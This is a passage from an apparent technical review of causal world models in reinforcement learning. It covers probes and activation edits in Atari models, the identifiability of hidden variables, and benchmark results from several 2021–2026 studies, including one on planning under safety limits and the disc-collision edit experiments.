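Zhang also replaced one token at a time with zeros, an average token or a random one. The tokens' order of importance was nearly the same for all three replacements. The most important token in Breakout covered part of the score and the bricks, and replacing it changed about half of the predicted tokens. The effect of replacing a token was moderately correlated with its distance from the ball in Breakout (about 0.56) but only weakly in Pong (0.13).

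None of these tests separated a cause from its correlates. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stays so close to the ball's height that a probe for either could succeed by reading the other. Shifting activations along the direction that represents the ball might also change the paddle's represented position. The token test, like an importance map, shows that a part of the screen matters but not why.

### Different variables, same predictions

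The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of test, because more than one set of hidden variables can predict the same observations equally well. Suppose a robot has a left and a right motor, with speeds L and R. An observer sees only how fast the robot moves forward and how sharply it turns, which in suitable units are

forward speed = L + R

turning rate = L − R

If L and R vary independently and follow normal distributions with the same spread, the forward speed and turning rate are also independent and normally distributed. A model with two hidden variables called "throttle" and "steering" then fits the observations exactly as well as one with two motors, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

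The models differ in how they represent interventions. In one, stopping the left motor sets L to 0, which makes the forward speed R and the turning rate −R, so the robot turns whenever it moves. In the other, setting the throttle to 0 stops the forward motion but leaves the turning unchanged, and setting the steering to 0 leaves the robot going straight, so neither intervention matches the effect of a broken motor.

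A component of a model is identifiable if the available data determine it. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, argue against requiring a unique answer in most cases, because some differences between models are harmless. For example, if a robot arm pushes a red and a blue block, one model may store the red block first and another the blue block. They still make the same predictions and support the same decisions if each applies its actions to the right block. Measuring positions in different units is also harmless. But describing two motors in terms of throttle and steering matters to someone who wants to know what happens when a motor fails.

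Several kinds of evidence can remove the ambiguity:

- **Interventions on the hidden variables.** Recordings with the left motor switched off show the turning rate mirroring the forward speed. The motor model can explain this by changing one variable, while the other has to make its steering depend on its throttle.
- **Assumptions about distributions.** Suppose each motor's speed is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The robot can then reach its top forward speed of 2 only with both motors at 1, when it can't be turning. Throttle and steering are no longer independent, so a learner that assumes independent causes can reject them.
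- **Labels.** Someone can measure the motors and train the model to match.

Varying the robot's actions doesn't necessarily help. Kori and Russo treat a prediction given an action as a prediction given do(action) under much the same conditions as for an online learner. A model that meets these conditions can predict the effects of the robot's usual commands, whether it represents them as motors or as throttle and steering. Its choice of variables matters when something other than a familiar command changes the robot.

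### An early benchmark for causal world models

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) built two environments in which researchers could control the causal graph while the models received only images. In the first, heavier blocks could push lighter ones, and each block's weight was either shown by its shade of colour or hidden. In the second, objects changed colour according to a chosen graph, and an action set one object's colour regardless of its usual causes.

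In one comparison, networks with a separate part for each object generally did better than ordinary networks, which store the whole scene together, especially when one change could set off a long chain of others. When each action could affect at most one other object, however, plain autoencoders were among the best models. All the networks had difficulty with larger scenes. Those with a separate, directional rule for each object scored over 90 at identifying the correct state ten steps ahead when the scene had three blocks, but only about 50 when it had five.

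In the block environment, most models predicted fairly well, but planning with them often worked only slightly better than acting at random.

Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, later added an explicit causal graph to eight models and tested them on similar environments. They changed one variable in a simulated scene, simulated what would follow, and checked whether each model picked the correct result from a set of candidates. On a task with three bodies attracting one another, adding the graph roughly doubled success on average, and one model went from 11% to 41%.

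This improvement depended partly on labels, which let the method match its variables to the simulator's true state during training. Ding and colleagues prove that the method finds the correct graph, but only if this matching fixes what every variable means. In the robot example, that amounts to giving the model information about the motors.

### High reward with poor predictions

Ke and colleagues found models that predicted well but were of little use for planning. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed that the reverse also happens. They trained three agents with explicit world models on three simple control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. Two of the agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn partly from rewards. The third, LeWM, learns only to predict its own encoding of the next images, then uses those predictions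 to plan.

They define a model as faithful if its internal state distinguishes every state of the environment and if predicting forward from an encoded state gives the same result as encoding what actually happens later. They measure the second condition with latent rollout consistency, the R² between the predicted internal states and those encoded from the real later observations.

Probes can miss violations of the second condition. To show this, the team planned with the cart's true simulator and added noise to its transitions. A probe could still read the current state perfectly, but the rollouts got worse and the reward fell.

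Reward could be a poor guide to consistency in the trained agents. When TD-MPC2 learned from single images plus the true velocities, it earned a reward of 865 on the cart task, almost as much as the 878 it earned from the full physical state. But its consistency over 30 steps was 5%, compared with 83.4% for the full-state version. LeWM, which learned from images, had a consistency of 96.7% over ten steps but earned only 151, because ten steps cover only a fraction of the swing-up.

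Images are harder to learn from partly because a single frame doesn't show velocity. Providing the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency from 29.6% to 80.8%. Another reason is that pixels depend on the physical state in a complicated way. Given scrambled versions of the state instead of images, LeWM solved the task with one layer of scrambling but not with two, although neither version lost any information. A model can therefore fail to learn the dynamics even when its input contains all the necessary information.

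Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that reward-trained agents may compensate for bad world models with predictive information in their policy and value networks. This fits the finding that P-learning can extract accurate dynamics from Q-values. If they are right, examining an agent's explicit world model may not reveal what the agent has learned about its environment.

### Training on longer predictions

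In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) tried to fix the poor rollouts. Their model predicts how fast its internal state is changing and adds up these changes over 10 to 40 steps during training, so training penalizes small errors that compound over time. The model learns without rewards and plans by searching for actions that bring its internal state close to an encoded picture of the goal.

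The table shows the results from images. Agreement measures how well a linear transformation plus a shift maps one training run's internal states onto another's. The maximum reward is 1,000. "One-step baseline" and "world2vec" are the versions trained to distinguish the true future from false ones.

| | Consistency over 1 second | Agreement between runs | Pendulum reward | Arm reward | Cart reward |
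|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 43.4% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 87.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 99.5% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| One-step baseline | 51.2% | 88.3% | 3 | 104 | 154 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 95.5% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

Better rollouts made planning possible on the pendulum and the arm, but not on the cart. The two agents trained with rewards solved all three tasks despite less accurate rollouts.

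Schmidt and colleagues use agreement between runs as an empirical check on identifiability, since a representation that every run learns is at least not an arbitrary one among many. But high agreement alone doesn't establish that a model has found the separate causes. LeWM's runs agreed almost perfectly, yet their one-second rollouts were useless. The comparison also allows any linear mixing of the variables, so a model that represents the motors would agree perfectly with one that represents throttle and steering.

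In a further experiment on 71 chaotic systems, random disturbances made the true state easier to recover. The median R² of the best linear reconstruction rose from about 0.8 with no disturbances to 0.98 at the highest level. The disturbances moved the systems in directions they would not have moved in by themselves, much as Ghosh's random actions made recorded demonstrations more informative.

### When explicit causal structure helps

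A model that represents separate causes should have an advantage when someone combines interventions in a new way. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in simulated systems with 10 or 20 variables, each of which depended on a few others at the previous step. The training data included random interventions on one variable at a time. A planner then simulated six possible actions for three steps, discarded those that would push a particular variable past a safety limit, and chose among the rest.

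The causal model learned a graph and a separate rule for each variable, and an action replaced the rule of the variable it set. Ordinary networks received the action as an extra input. Madapathi also tested the ordinary networks with a "do-wrapper", which overwrote the variables set by the action with their correct values before continuing the simulation.

The table shows unsafe choices on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true rules and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions have no effect. The ordinary network here is a variational autoencoder, the best of three ordinary types on the smaller systems.

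| | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model, observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary network | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary network with do-wrapper | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Causal model, learned variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

With ten variables and familiar actions, the causal model was not reliably safer than the ordinary network with the do-wrapper. It did better in only 8 of 15 paired runs, and the difference between 0.25 and 0.31 was within the noise. Madapathi notes that when nothing hidden affects both the actions and their results, ordinary prediction needs enough data but doesn't need a causal graph.

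The causal model's advantage was clearer when an action set two variables at once, which never happened in training. The model was safer than the ordinary network with the do-wrapper in 13 of 15 runs, because it could combine rules it had learned separately. It also had lower prediction error than each ordinary model in all 396 comparisons and recovered every ten-variable graph exactly. The setting suited the causal model, since it could observe every variable and had the same general form as the simulated systems.

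When the causal model had to learn its own variables, it did worse than the ordinary networks. An action on the third observed variable changed the model's third internal variable, but nothing in training ensured that the two represented the same thing. This is an example of the motor problem. Applying do() to the wrong variable can be worse than having no explicit do().

A sparse graph wasn't always necessary either. One model with learned variables had a graph with every possible arrow, but it was trained on pairs of outcomes that differed only in the action. It scored 0.20 on ten-variable systems with familiar actions, the lowest of any model. Training the ordinary networks on the same pairs did not make them safer.

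The paper also withdraws an earlier claim that causal structure reduced safety violations 36-fold. The earlier model had learned an empty graph in every run. The true graph had eight arrows, so the learned graph always differed from it by eight, which the first version of the paper had presented as a precise result. The old safety task also required no knowledge of indirect effects and mostly tested whether models could handle action values outside their training range.

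### Checking the whole future after one edit

Zhang checked only the next prediction after each activation edit, whereas Liu and Chen checked 12 steps of their colliding-disc network's predictions. To build their edits, Liu and Chen compared the network's hidden states with and without a change in one disc's velocity, for 1,024 examples, and found that four directions captured enough of the difference. They then fitted a simple formula that calculated an edit along those directions from the current positions and velocities and the requested change.

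An edit that makes a disc's velocity appear higher at the next step may have altered only the part of the hidden state that the output layer reads, and not the part that determines the disc's later motion. Checking the predictions over 12 steps is a harder test. The disc must also travel farther and perhaps hit the other disc sooner, sending it off in a different direction, and the other disc's velocity must stay the same until the collision. An edit to a mere correlate of velocity would be unlikely to produce all these effects.

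Liu and Chen fixed the procedure and repeated it on three newly trained networks. An edit had to meet all the criteria in at least 80% of cases, both with and without collisions.

| | Without a collision | With a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 87% | 91% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 92% |
| Network 3 | 71% | 97% |

Two of the three networks passed, which met the standard set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three, and edits aimed at the wrong disc or made at the wrong time did not produce the intended result. The formula also worked in about 90% of cases for changes to both components of a disc's velocity at once, although the team had fitted it only to single changes.

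The position edits failed, which was clear only from the controls. The edited rollouts looked accurate enough, but so did rollouts with a random edit or no edit, presumably because the requested shifts were too small to change the path much.

Networks may not need training on counterfactual trajectories to predict how a change in velocity alters a path. Networks trained only on ordinary trajectories followed the correct altered path in 88% of cases when they received an observation with both velocity components changed, compared with 96% for those trained on single changes. Liu and Chen did not test the four-direction edits on the networks trained only on ordinary trajectories.

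Edits along the four directions affect the network's model of motion, but the directions are not the model itself. Within one step, almost all of an edit's effect had spread to the rest of the hidden state, so a researcher who looked only at those directions would miss most of the computation that carries the change forward.

A similar test could address the question that the Pong probes left open. One could edit IRIS's activations to change the ball's position, then let the model generate the next second of play. If the model has learned the causal structure correctly, the opponent's paddle should start to follow the ball. If one moves the paddle instead, the ball should continue on its path unless the two meet, and the paddle should move back toward the ball.
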